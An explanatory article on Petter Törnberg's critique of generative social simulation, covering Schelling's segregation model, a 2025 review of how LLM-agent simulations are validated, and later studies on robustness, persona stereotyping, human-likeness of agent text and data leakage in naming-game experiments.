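# Petter Törnberg's critique of generative social simulation

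## What is generative social simulation, and which old problems was it meant to solve?

Generative social simulation is a research method that uses a large language model (LLM) to produce each agent's decisions in a simulated society. LLMs, such as the models behind ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given passage. Researchers give the agents descriptions of people to act out, let them interact, and study the patterns that form in the group. The method became popular in 2023. It is the newest branch of agent-based modeling, a form of computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact, and group patterns arise from their behavior.

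Petter Törnberg, an associate professor in computational social science at the University of Amsterdam, builds generative social simulations and criticizes them. He came to the subject from physics and complex systems. His doctoral thesis, *Worse than Complex* (2017), included a network model of how collective mobilization spreads, and since 2023 he has worked on simulated social media platforms with LLM agents. On the podcast *Mindscape* in September 2025, he told its host, the physicist Sean Carroll, that he had "tended to be on the more skeptical side" about the approach. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 published simulations and concluded that language models may worsen the decades-old problem of validating agent-based models.

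### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how far neighborhoods can separate by color when nobody organizes the separation. He set out his models first in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and then at length in a journal article, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). The best-known model places 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving the other 70 squares empty. A counter stays where it is if at least half of the counters on the eight squares around it are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square where that is true.

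If a star has six neighbors, two stars and four zeros, only 33 percent of its neighbors are stars. That is less than half, so it has to move. If the nearest suitable square has three stars and two zeros around it, 60 percent of the neighbors there are stars, and the star stops there.

The move also changes the mix of neighbors for other counters. In the old neighborhood, another star had six neighbors, of which three were stars, the half it needed. With one star gone, it has two out of five, or 40 percent, and must move too. At the new address, a zero had two zeros among its four neighbors. The arriving star makes that two out of five, so the zero leaves, and the stars around it then have a larger share of stars among their neighbors.

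On the board that Schelling printed, 43 counters did not satisfy the rule at the start. On average, 53 percent of a zero's neighbors were zeros, and 46 percent of a star's neighbors were stars. By the time no counter had a reason to move, these averages had risen to about five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars, and the share of counters with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from roughly 10 to 40 percent. Moving the counters in a different order from the same starting board produced an even more lopsided result. The rule did not require this separation, since regularly alternating stars and zeros on a full board gives every counter four neighbors of each kind and satisfies them all, but the moves do not produce that pattern.

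Segregation in Schelling's model depends heavily on the required share of like neighbors for each counter. When that share was a half or more, like neighbors outnumbered unlike ones by more than 4 to 1. When Schelling lowered it to about a third, the ratio was less than 1.5 to 1. Törnberg described almost complete segregation to Carroll among agents who tolerated 70 or 80 percent unlike neighbors, but Schelling's own boards don't show this. The preferences that segregated those boards are mild in the narrower sense that a counter can have unlike neighbors as long as they don't outnumber the like ones.

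Checkerboard models of society predate Schelling. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traced the idea to James Sakoda's 1949 dissertation, in which counters move according to positive, neutral or negative attitudes toward every other counter on the board. Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is, with some qualifications, a special case of Sakoda's. Sakoda claimed only to offer students of social structure "a possible explanation of its dynamics".

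Schelling's result is also only a possible explanation. He showed that a wish not to be outnumbered, together with free movement, is enough to produce separated neighborhoods, but not that any real city became segregated this way. In Larooij and Törnberg's terms, agent-based models give sufficient explanations and not necessary ones, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Schelling himself gave an example when he changed the rule so that each counter needed three of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares, regardless of how many of the other kind were there. The board finished with just over 75 percent like neighbors, close to the earlier result, and someone who saw only the two finished boards would have had a hard time telling which rule had produced which.

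Schelling also acknowledged that he had left out organized discrimination and the sorting of people by income. He thought his own subject might rank third, behind those two, in importance for civil rights and social equity. Törnberg, who spent about four years as a postdoctoral researcher in a geography department, told Carroll that geographers hardly engage with Schelling's model, since they explain segregation through structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black districts. He thinks both accounts are true to a degree but difficult to connect.

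### Two complaints

Agent-based modeling grew quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s, when computers became cheap enough for most researchers, and it gained its own journal and scholarly association. It stalled from about 2010. Larooij and Törnberg attribute its limited adoption in the social sciences mainly to two complaints.

One problem is that the agents are too simple to stand for people. Modelers described their agents in theory as intelligent, adaptive and shaped by their past, but mostly programmed them with if-then rules or a quantity to maximize. The programs rarely included beliefs, memories or the stories people tell. Defenders replied that the simplicity is deliberate, because a short rule lets a reader see why the pattern forms. That is a good reply for Schelling's model of neighborhoods, but a weaker one for political argument on social media, where what people say to each other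 is part of the mechanism. As Törnberg put it to Carroll, the cultural and the structural cannot really be separated there.

The other complaint is that modelers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, without data to support them. Each rule brings parameters, which are numbers the modeler can set (such as the "half" in Schelling's rule), and a model with enough free parameters can fit almost anything. Larooij and Törnberg repeat John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so testing them all soon becomes impossible. With five values to test for each parameter, three parameters require 125 runs and ten require almost ten million.

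Many of these models are also mathematically chaotic. A small difference in the starting positions can produce a completely different outcome, which makes results hard to reproduce. And because modelers usually build each model for a single question, two models of the same phenomenon may have too little in common to compare, so findings do not accumulate from one study to the next. Larooij and Törnberg write that the models "could almost never be replicated" and that some findings turned out to be software bugs, but they cite only one work, from 2007, for this strong claim.

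The two complaints are hard to address together, because more detailed agents have more parameters, which take more data to estimate, while a model with few parameters leaves its agents too simple to behave like people. In the 2010s, as digital records of human behavior accumulated, much of computational social science turned to analyzing those records instead of building simulations.

### Agents that run on a language model

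Language models offered a way around the first complaint. Törnberg told Carroll that until a few years ago, it was practically impossible to build an agent that could reason and use language, because the modeler would have had to construct the reasoning piece by piece. An LLM produces something resembling that reasoning when prompted. Modelers also use LLMs to help write simulation code. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) rightly distinguishes this from generative simulation, in which the LLM replaces the agent's decision rule.

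Generative social simulation started with a 2023 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, usually called Smallville after its setting. They placed LLM agents in a virtual town resembling the computer game *The Sims* and reported that the agents' behavior looked human and that social patterns formed among them. Larooij and Törnberg say this study set off the field's rapid growth.

A generative agent of this kind might play a retired teacher, for example. The researcher starts with a persona, which describes her in ordinary words, including her age, her politics, and her fondness for fishing. Some researchers write personas by hand, while others have an LLM write them or derive them from survey data. As the simulation runs, the program records what happens to the teacher, and a memory module retrieves the entries relevant to the present moment. A planning module has the LLM write a plan for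 her, which the program also stores.

When the teacher's turn comes, the program combines these pieces into a prompt, the text that the LLM receives. The prompt describes who she is, what she remembers, what she had planned and what is in front of her now, and the LLM responds with what such a person might do. The program then converts the response into a change in the shared environment, such as marking a toilet as occupied or delivering a message to a neighbor. That change can appear in the neighbor's next prompt, and the neighbor's response may in turn change the teacher's situation. This interaction makes the simulation an agent-based model rather than a set of separate interviews.

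Some simulations are simpler, such as the social media platform that Törnberg described to Carroll. He and his co-author took its personas from the American National Election Studies, a detailed survey of US citizens. An agent sees some of the day's news and a timeline of posts, and can write a post, repost someone else's or follow another user. It has no coded rule for whom to follow. Instead, the researchers give a language model the persona and the situation and ask how that person would act.

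This looked like progress on the first complaint. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, an earlier version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) grant that LLMs make it trivial to create agents that remember, argue and hold realistic conversations, and they call the excitement understandable. They also quote the Smallville study's description of what it achieved as "believable human behavior".

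Believability, though, is about how the output looks to an observer, while the second complaint was about whether a model matches the world. An agent can convincingly play a retired teacher while real retired teachers behave differently. The LLM's training text does contain an enormous amount of data about people, but nobody selected it to represent the population in the simulation, and the modeler cannot look up what the LLM took from it. In Schelling's model, anyone can read the rule, see why a counter moved, and change the threshold from a half to a third. The corresponding rule for a generative agent is a prompt plus the billions of parameters in a neural network.

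### What it means to test such a model

Validation means checking how well a model represents the part of the world it is about. A researcher who applied Schelling's board to a particular city could compare the share of neighbors from the same group at the end of a run with the share in census records.

Researchers calibrate a model before making that comparison, setting its parameters so that its behavior fits real data. The same researcher might ask residents the smallest share of neighbors from their own group they would accept, and use their answer instead of Schelling's half. The exact figure matters because Schelling found that segregation rises steeply as the required share increases from about 35 to 50 percent. An LLM agent has no such number to adjust. The modeler can reword the prompt or train the LLM further, but it is hard to predict how either will change the agent's behavior.

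A simulation has face validity when it looks plausible to the people, or the models, that judge it. Park and colleagues interviewed their Smallville agents about their memories and plans, then had crowd-workers (people paid to do small online tasks) rate how believable the answers were. Good ratings on such a test are evidence that the answers suit the characters, but very little evidence of how people in a real town would behave.

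Larooij and Törnberg build their review on the most demanding term, operational validity. They take the definition from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent, who asks whether a model's output "has the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". Suppose a health agency wants to know what share of people will stay at home as an epidemic grows. A simulation has operational validity for that purpose if it gets this share right to within a few percentage points over the range of infection levels the agency cares about, even if its agents' conversations are stilted. Lifelike conversations would not make up for predicting twice the real share.

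On this definition, a model can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. Schelling's checkerboard could show that a mechanism can work, even though he thought the quantities he measured on it were unlikely to have any counterpart in the living world. But a simulation meant to predict how a platform's users will react to a new kind of news feed needs figures that match those users.

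## How do published simulations test themselves, according to the 2025 review?

Larooij and Törnberg checked whether published simulations had shown operational validity for their own stated purposes. They released a first version of the review as a preprint in April 2025 and submitted it to *Artificial Intelligence Review* the same month. The journal put a revised version online on 18 November 2025, under the new title about validation, and later placed it in the January 2026 volume, so some authors cite it as a 2026 paper.

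The preprint and the journal version report the same counts. The journal version adds a question about whether each study's checks suited its purpose, a standard for answering it, a cost estimate in dollars, and an acknowledgment that one person coded the studies. Some of its wording is also milder. In the preprint, Larooij and Törnberg wrote that none of the existing studies had done the necessary sensitivity analysis (changing a model's settings to see how much the result changes). In the journal, they wrote of a "widespread failure" to do it and credited the field with "important signs of progress".

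### How the review chose its studies

On 27 March 2025, the reviewers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "generative agent". The search returned 209 results, according to the journal version. The preprint gave this number as 35, which is the size of the final sample. The reviewers also searched the reference lists of the papers they kept, which included several earlier surveys of the field.

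To qualify, a study had to use LLMs to generate the behavior of several agents, let those agents affect one another, and explicitly aim to simulate human social behavior. Larooij and Törnberg left out papers about completing tasks, papers that only offered a software framework, reviews, and anything not in English. The interaction requirement excluded a study of electric vehicle charging in which each agent decided alone. It also excluded a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with real people. The review therefore provides little information about how well a single agent can imitate a particular person.

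Thirty-five studies remained. Ten simulated conversations or other written content, ten simulated group dynamics such as conformity and polarization, and eight simulated the spread of information, attitudes or norms through a network. A study could count under more than one topic.

### Five kinds of check

Many teams asked judges whether the simulation was convincing. The judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), crowd-workers or LLMs. In a 2022 study, for example, Park and colleagues generated conversations for a synthetic version of Reddit and tested whether people could tell them from real conversations.

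Even more teams compared their results with a social pattern established by earlier research. Orlando and colleagues looked for the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. Their agents reproduced it, but this is weak evidence of human-like behavior. Popular people appear on many lists of friends, so they push up the average in almost any network where some members have more friends than others. If one agent has three friends who know nobody else, three of the four agents have one friend each, and that friend has three. An LLM's training data may also have included descriptions of the pattern.

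Comparison with data from real people is a harder test. Liu and colleagues set up their agents with part of a set of Amazon purchase histories, then checked whether the agents' later purchases resembled the rest. This kind of comparison revealed a mismatch when Yang and colleagues simulated the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later ones. Their agents followed the herd more strongly than people do.

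A few teams tested internal consistency by changing something in the simulation and checking whether the outcome changed as expected. Hua and colleagues did this in a simulation of world wars by revealing the countries' identities to the agents and giving them counterfactual information. Larooij and Törnberg call such tests "relatively common", although their table shows only four.

The remaining kind of check compares a simulation with an earlier one. Yu and colleagues built a cheaper version of the Smallville agents, printed some of the agents' answers, and concluded that cutting costs had not obviously made the agents less believable. This kind of check can be no stronger than the evidence for the earlier simulation, which here was mainly believability ratings.

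Larooij and Törnberg recorded whether each study used a check as its main method or as supporting evidence:

| Kind of check | Classed as | Main method | Supporting |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Judgment by people or LLMs | Subjective | 12 | 2 |
| Well-known social patterns | Subjective | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier models, compared by argument | Subjective | 1 | 3 |
| Data from real people | Objective | 12 | 4 |
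| Internal consistency | Objective | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier models, compared by measurement | Objective | 1 | 2 |

The main-method column adds up to 41 because some studies had more than one main method. Fifteen of the 35 studies used only subjective checks, and 22 used only subjective checks as their main method. About half made some objective comparison with outside evidence.

The figure of 22 includes studies that relied mainly on believability, as judged by humans or LLMs, and studies that compared their results with known social patterns. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites it as the number of studies in the first group alone, which is an easy misreading of the preprint. Some of the social patterns are measurable. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, tested whether their agents formed a scale-free network, in which a few members have very many links and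 most have few. A different coder might reasonably have classified that as an objective check.

### What would count as a good test

The journal version sets out three minimum requirements for good validation:

- Purpose alignment: the check concerns the mechanism or outcome that the researchers want to learn about.
- External grounding: the evidence comes from human data or from experimental benchmarks that the researchers registered in advance.
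- Robustness: the researchers report several runs and, where feasible, vary some of the key settings.

Larooij and Törnberg did not publish a score for each study, so the review does not show how many of the 35 would pass. Overall, they judge that even studies with objective measures and empirical data rarely achieve operational validity.

Many simulations of social media fail on purpose alignment. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new feed algorithm would reduce polarization, and validates its simulation by showing that the agents' posts resemble real tweets. The algorithm's effect depends on who reacts to whom, how often, and what the feed then shows other users. Two simulations could produce equally realistic posts but predict different effects because their agents share posts at completely different rates, and the team could not determine which prediction to believe by checking writing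 style.

In the preprint, Larooij and Törnberg allow one exception, for algorithms that themselves use the stylistic features being checked. I would add another for cases where style affects how users react. LLM agents tend to write more politely than people, so a simulation of online anger could go wrong because its agents give each other too little to be angry about. Checking the tone of the posts is useful then, but the team still has to check the reactions.

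External grounding is missing when an LLM judges the output of another LLM. Both are trained on similar text, so they may misrepresent how a retired teacher talks in the same way, and the judge will then miss the error. Yu and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 to decide whether a person or an AI had written their agents' responses. Research has also found that LLM judges tend to favor their own output. The test is less circular when the judge has human material for comparison, as when Jarrett and colleagues had an LLM compare generated critiques with real ones.

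Some studies have found that LLMs judge about as well as human raters. Larooij and Törnberg take this as a reason for caution about human raters, since untrained people are bad at recognizing AI-generated text. In the preprint they add that the design of the test matters, because it is easier to fool people with a single text than with a synthetic and a real one side by side.

On robustness, the 2025 review reports that most of the studies rest on a single run, and compares this to drawing general conclusions from a single case. An LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a different answer can change what every other agent sees next. If a simulated platform splits into two hostile camps in its only run, we can't tell whether the same setup would do so in 29 runs out of 30 or in only three.

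### What repetition costs

Larooij and Törnberg partly blame the price of LLMs. They imagine a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 LLM calls. If each call uses 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and 100 of output, the run uses 10 million tokens of each. In June 2025, OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-4.1 nano, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, so the run would cost $5. On the more capable GPT-4.1, at $2 and $8 per million, it would cost $100.

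Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs. These cost $5,000 on GPT-4.1 nano and $100,000 on GPT-4.1. The review gives the GPT-4.1 cost as $500,000, which is five times too high.

For a newer model, the cost of a run in this example is ten times the sum of the model's prices for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 and $25, a run would cost $300 and the sweep $300,000. Real simulations may cost much more, because 100 tokens is only about 75 words, which is hardly enough for a persona, some memories and a timeline of posts. With 2,000 input tokens per call, the $100 run on GPT-4.1 would cost $480.

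Researchers avoid large sweeps because of these costs, but cost is a poor reason to run a small simulation only once. Thirty runs of the basic example would have cost $150 on GPT-4.1 nano. However, most of the reviewed studies date from 2023 and 2024, when capable models were more expensive.

### How far to trust the counts

Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that using a single coder may have introduced bias, but suggest that this matters less when classifying validation methods. This is only partly convincing, because the coder had to decide which check was a study's main one and whether a comparison was subjective, and the figures of 15 and 22 depend on those decisions. The claim about single runs is even harder to assess because they give no count.

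The review also has signs of hasty editing. Both versions give the number of studies about spread through networks as "8 out of 29", though the sample is 35. The 29 is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the reported average of 1.63 topics per study matches a sample of 35 (the topic counts add up to 57). The journal version's table of validation methods lists Orlando and colleagues twice and omits Ferraro and colleagues. Neither correcting these errors nor moving a few studies between categories would change the main result.

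The review's age is a bigger problem. Many of its 35 studies were preprints, and their authors may have added better checks before publication. The field has also grown a lot since the review's search. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. Many of those results are surely irrelevant, but 35 studies from before April 2025 no longer represent the whole field.

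### Does later work bear the review out?

Later surveys describe similar habits. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) finds that much of the literature still presents a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and does little to measure how results vary between runs. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) found that most of the 21 studies it examined compared the agents' average behavior with a human average, while fewer compared the spread around it. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points to a better example, AgentSociety, a platform whose developers compared its results with large surveys of real people.

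The most direct evidence on robustness comes from an experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs of LLM agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none.

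Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. The researchers changed only the layout, writing the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

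In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* that the cooperation rates behind the GPT-5.2 result were 98.2 percent with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the list. A team that tried only the paragraph could have repeated its simulation 30 times, seen almost complete cooperation, and called the finding robust. Repeating a simulation helps rule out chance, but it can't reveal the effect of an arbitrary choice that all the runs share.

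Interaction between language models often made the problem worse. When GPT-5.2 played against simple programmed opponents, such as one that copies the other player's last move, the change from paragraph to list shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points. Against another GPT-5.2 agent, the shift was 75 points. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. These results are a good reason to heed the warning in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that researchers tend to confuse validating an agent with validating a simulation.

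Other changes mattered less. Presenting the game's history differently usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. Not every large effect is a defect, however. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. When Ye and colleagues connected like-minded agents slightly more often at the start, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 percent. They treat the starting network as a condition on any claim about echo chambers because who knows whom, unlike the layout of a persona, is part of the phenomenon.

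Some of Ye and colleagues' smaller results did not hold up in their own follow-up. In May, they found that showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased the clustering of like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the longer feed no longer had a significant effect, but more frequent activity did. They had changed their statistical tests, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect of the longer feed on their measure of clustering also fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

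The experiments support the review's case for requiring robustness checks, but they cover only two simulations and do not compare the agents with people. An agent that cooperated at the same rate under every layout could still be a bad model of a human player. Ye and colleagues answer the objection that thorough checks are too demanding by arguing that the effort should depend on the claim, so a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs fewer checks than one that recommends a policy.

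In *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a 2026 position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues agree that the field has no consensus on validation. They fear that people will use untested simulators for high-stakes decisions, and want researchers to develop shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible tests instead of expanding the field. Larooij and Törnberg are less hopeful about shared standards, because agent-based modelers have proposed them for decades and few have adopted them.

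## Why might language-model agents be poor stand-ins for people?

Törnberg doubts that LLM agents can stand in for people, partly because nobody can see the reasons for their choices, giving an agent a persona tends to produce a stereotype, and the model's training data may have included the expected result.

### Agents without a readable rule

A generative agent has no readable rule like the one in Schelling's segregation model. When an agent playing a retired teacher reposts an angry message, the researcher can ask it why, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not describe what caused the repost. Larooij and Törnberg call LLMs "black-box" models and argue that they make agent-based models harder to interpret, standardize and replicate. If researchers don't know why the agents act as they do, they can't fully explain the group patterns that result.

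A defender of generative social simulation can answer that psychologists can't observe their subjects' thoughts directly either. Psychologists change one part of a situation, keep the rest fixed and compare the results, and researchers can do the same with LLM agents as often as their budget allows.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, used the naming game, a standard model of how a group settles on an arbitrary word. In each round, two paired agents pick a name without seeing each other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on networks where each agent played only its three neighbors, and gave them a memory of their last two, five or ten plays. Across 432 runs, a longer memory slowed agreement on evenly connected networks and sped it up on more clustered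 ones. Because the researchers set the memory and the network themselves, they could attribute these differences to the settings. They also found that a short rule called fictitious play predicts the agents' choices well. Under this rule, an agent picks the name its partners are most likely to pick, judging by their recent choices.

Varying the environment can recover a readable rule for the agents' behavior after the fact. But the rule may come largely from the prompt, which told each agent to study its history and decide which letter was most likely to succeed next. That instruction nearly describes fictitious play. With another prompt the agents might follow a different rule, and only data from people can show whether people follow either.

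Some measured effects are also unexplained. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran a naming game with only two letters, M and Q. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. With the two letters swapped throughout its memory, it chose Q in only 45 percent. If the choice depended only on past successes and failures, the two percentages would be about the same, so the letter itself affected the choices of this model, Llama 3.1. Because the experiment doesn't explain why, a researcher who replaced the letters with two political slogans would have to measure the effect again.

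### Too typical to be a population

A persona leaves out almost everything that distinguishes people who fit the same description. Two retired teachers who vote for the same party and like fishing may disagree about immigration because of a neighbor, a divorce or a strike thirty years ago. The LLM has only the description, so it tends to give the views that its training text associates with such a person. One such answer can be reasonable, but in a population of a thousand simulated people, everyone ends up with the views typical of their description.

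Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared language models' answers with those of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They wrote a persona from each respondent's survey data and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as that person. The traits in the personas accounted for 19 percent of the variation in the respondents' answers. In the models' answers, the same traits produced variation equal to 62 percent (Gemini) and 47 percent (GPT-5-mini) of the total variation among respondents.

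The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for each profile than real people's were, but they correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the real person each persona was based on. When the same prompt was run repeatedly, the answers varied only 12 percent as much as those of people with the same profile. One suspected cause is the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, which other researchers have found reduces the variety of its output. Suchecki and Florès caution that this finding does not establish the cause in the models they tested.

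A lack of variety among agents can distort a simulation of a group more than an error in the average. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the example of 100 people who might join a riot. One joins unprompted, another joins once one person has, the next once two have, and so on, until all 100 are taking part. If every agent instead waited for the average number of people to join first, about 50, nobody would start.

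Models also misrepresent how groups differ. In a 2025 article on "machine bias", Boelaert and colleagues had several models answer World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They sorted the survey's respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They gave the models an interview-style description of each group and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' answers. The models' answers varied too little from group to group. The groups they represented most accurately also changed with the model and the topic, so their errors followed no stable pattern. Pollsters therefore can't correct for this bias as they could for a known lean toward, say, educated city-dwellers, because its direction is unknown until someone surveys the people concerned.

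da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced these results from the original files and then tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They scored 164 combinations of model version, question and way of eliciting the answer. The median score for closeness to each group's real answers was 0.83 out of 1. The median score for structure, which is high when the same pairs of groups resemble each other in the model and in the survey, was only 0.06. Some models produced as much difference between groups as the survey contains, but rarely between the right groups. Further training on Mexican survey data brought the models' average answer for Mexico closer to the real one without improving the overall score for groups within Mexico. Naming a country in the prompt does not solve the problem either, since *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated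 Value Personas* (2026) reports that the answers still fall short of that country's position and cluster much more tightly than real ones.

Boelaert and colleagues found that personas changed the answers too little, while Suchecki and Florès found that they changed them too much. The results probably differ because Suchecki and Florès included personal values in their personas, such as the importance of tradition, and the models relied on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. Age and marital status provide fewer such clues.

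### Does it help to know the person better?

The obvious remedy is to describe each person more fully. Park and colleagues' 2024 study, which the review excluded, used long interviews to build agents of about 1,000 real people. The agents matched these people's answers to a large US survey 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if people repeated 80 percent of their answers, their agents would get 68 percent right. This was strong evidence that a model can do more than reproduce a demographic stereotype.

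Newer tests of such agents are less encouraging. Suchecki and Florès summarize 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues (2026) of "digital twins", agents built from detailed data on particular people. The twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.2 on average, and varied less than the humans' answers did. Richer data made the differences between twins somewhat more realistic but did not enable the twins to reproduce each person's answers.

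These two figures conflict less than they seem to. If 90 percent of people answer yes to a question, an agent that always answers yes is right 90 percent of the time, but its answers don't help identify who says no. Answering this way raises the match rate but not the correlation. The interviews may also have contained more useful information than the data used to create the twins. But a simulation of polarization or protest depends on the people who depart from the majority, so the low correlation matters more for that purpose.

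### Telling the texts apart

Agents on a simulated social media platform also have to write like people. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit as particular users would. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these replies from human ones. When the prompt included a persona description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

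Giving the models a description of the user hardly helped. For most models, the classifier was as accurate or slightly more accurate when the description was included. Ten examples of the user's own replies worked better, cutting the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts cut it by another 2 to 10. A sample of someone's writing evidently conveys style that a summary of the person loses. But the setups whose replies were hardest to detect also drifted from what the users had actually said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning to the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical.

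In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested how well a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters could imitate X users' replies in English and German. They used political posts and replies from the first half of 2023. Their main measure, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many word sequences a generated text shares with the real one. When they prompted the model with a user's past replies, its replies scored 0.02 in English and 0.005 in German. Further training on such replies raised the English score to 0.24, but the German score to only 0.02.

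A separate program that predicted whether a user would reply was right 97 percent of the time in English and about 70 percent in German. The English figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the researchers treated every missing reply as a decision to ignore the post, although some users may never have seen it. Münker and colleagues recommend training models further and validating them in the same setting as the simulation. Pagan and colleagues found no reliable gain from further training, so its benefit seems to depend on the data and the measure.

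Both studies mostly used small models, and neither tested the strongest commercial ones. Human judges are also easier to fool than a classifier. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a Turing test in Finnish. Participants often mistook colloquial language for a sign of a human writer. A classifier may identify model-written text from features that readers don't notice, such as average word length, and these may not change how anyone reacts to a post. Pagan and colleagues still found differences in emotional tone after their improvements. These are more worrying for a simulation of political argument, because users do react to tone.

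### Did the agents invent a convention or remember one?

Data leakage occurs when a model appears to generate a new result but is reproducing one from its training text. An LLM's training text probably includes accounts of many famous social science experiments, so a simulation that repeats their findings may reveal nothing about how the agents interact. Törnberg made this argument in a dispute over the naming game.

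In their main experiment, Ashery and colleagues used 24 agents and ten letters. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five plays and described a game with one other player, without mentioning a group. Yet whole populations settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds in three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

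Some letters won much more often than others, even in models whose agents had shown no preference at the start. The researchers call this collective bias. They also added committed agents that always played an alternative to the agreed letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, first objected to a memory rule in the simulation's code. After a match, the rule reduces an agent's list of candidate names to the one that matched. This favors names that have already succeeded, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agents keep picking them.

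Their second objection was leakage. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by choosing alike, and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many, predicted the convergence. The 14 included only two of the four models from the original study, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test shows that the models can retrieve the relevant knowledge when a question points them to social science, but not that they draw on it during play.

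In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the memory rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. Each model answered five times, and every answer described a single player. Sticking with the first name that works makes sense with one partner, but it prevents general agreement in a population.

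Suppose agents 1 and 2 match on the letter Q, while agents 3 and 4 match on M. If all four stick with their first agreed letter, agents 1 and 2 fail to match whenever they meet agent 3 or 4. Only the original two of the six possible pairs ever succeed, and the group never settles on one letter.

The simulated populations escaped this trap because their agents usually switched letters after a failed match. In Ashery and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1, an agent that had matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 94 percent of the time, while one that had matched on M and then met a Q switched to Q 84 percent of the time. So if agents 1 and 3 meet, they will usually swap letters, leaving the group split two against two. But in about 15 percent of cases only agent 1 switches and M gains a player, while in about 5 percent only agent 3 switches and Q gains one. This imbalance can tip a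 group toward M, even though agents with an empty memory choose the two letters about equally often.

The reply also argues that agents carrying out the recommended strategy would have kept an established letter, yet committed minorities overturned it. It adds that Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it for the stronger one without any committed agents present.

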